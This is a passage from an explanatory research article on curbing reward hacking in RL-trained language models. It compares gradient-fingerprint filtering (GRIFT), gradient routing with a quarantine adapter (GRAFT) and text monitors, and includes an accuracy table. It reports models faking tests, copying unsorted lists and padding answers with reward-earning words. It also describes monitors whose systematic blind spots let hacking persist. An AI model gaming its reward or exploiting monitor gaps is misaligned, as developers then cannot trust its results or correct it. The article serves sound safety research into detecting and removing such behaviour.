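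On code, a response counted as honest if the model still solved the problem when given a wrong hint. By this test, only 9% to 10% of the responses in the hacking cluster were honest, compared with 55% to 59% in the honest cluster. GPT-5.3 had judged nearly all of its sample from the honest cluster to be honest, so it was unreliable on single responses, but it still identified the right cluster.

These clusters could suit gradient routing, which is harmed less by missing some hacks than by sending honest work to the quarantine adapter. But at the first two checkpoints on mathematics, about 35% of the hacking cluster was honest work, which might be too much. Nobody has yet reported using fingerprints as GRAFT's monitor.

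### Training on the filtered rollouts

Wang and colleagues used the fingerprints in a simpler way. They stopped RL before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses to the training problems and kept those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks and continued training with SFT on the rest. The gradient of SFT on a model's own correct answers is initially close to the policy gradient, so this resembles further RL without the rollouts that GRIFT removes.

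The table gives true accuracy in percent, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code and a 4-billion-parameter one on logic.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint where RL stopped | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| RL continued with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| SFT on random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| SFT on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
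| SFT on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| RL on clean prompts | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |

GRIFT did best on all three tasks, and on code it was the only filter that improved on the starting checkpoint. The test sets have only 440, 271 and 230 problems, so its lead over TRACE on mathematics and logic is within sampling error. But the quality of the selected data supports the ranking. On mathematics, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE.

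Filtering still left accuracy more than 11 points below RL on clean prompts. Part of the gap may come from stopping RL early and training on a fixed set of responses instead of sampling new ones. Wang and colleagues did not train on responses chosen by CoT-Monitor, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradients are better than a text monitor for choosing training responses.

### What labels require

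A developer can't label a behaviour that hasn't occurred. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model before RL so that it would discover hacks more consistently. The model then faked the test in 2.0% of its answers, which gives about 20 flagged rollouts in a batch of 1,024. In vGROUT's LeetCode environment, the initial rate of 0.09% would give about one per batch of that size, so the quarantine adapter would have much less to learn from at first.

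Hacks can also become too common for GRAFT to correct. In a harder version of a toy sorting task, the model copied the unsorted list on every prompt, even when this earned nothing, so it never produced the honest behaviour that the retained adapter was supposed to learn. GRAFT couldn't correct this because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty on flagged rollouts did slightly better on the real task.

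Which hacks the monitor misses may matter more than how many. In the toy environments, GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random 10% of the hacks it could normally detect. Systematic gaps can be worse, as in an addition task where the model earned extra reward for using words such as "indeed" and "actually". The monitor could detect "indeed", which appeared in about four fifths of these hacks before RL. When Ward and colleagues reversed the rule, so that the monitor missed "indeed" and caught the other words, the model still hacked in about 60% of cases after deletion.

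The monitors in the RL experiments were fixed rules, and none of the experiments shows what happens if a monitor flags many honest solutions. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the evidence comes from small models and simple monitors. Even with correct labels, using the quarantine adapter loses some useful learning, because unflagged honest rollouts train both adapters.

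In some environments, a developer may not need labels during RL. Ward and colleagues changed Countdown so that hacking was possible on only half of the prompts. In this version, telling the model to hack during training and removing the instruction afterwards worked as well as GRAFT. The same method worked less well when every prompt allowed hacking.

Before the first hack, when there are no rollouts to label, a developer could train the first monitor on hand-written examples. GRAFT could then take its gradients from the rollouts that the monitor flags. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a monitor on another model's text before RL, and their results suggest that such labels can be accurate, at least for one kind of cheating. The hand-written examples would then need to help the monitor recognize hacks, but their gradients wouldn't have to match those of RL.
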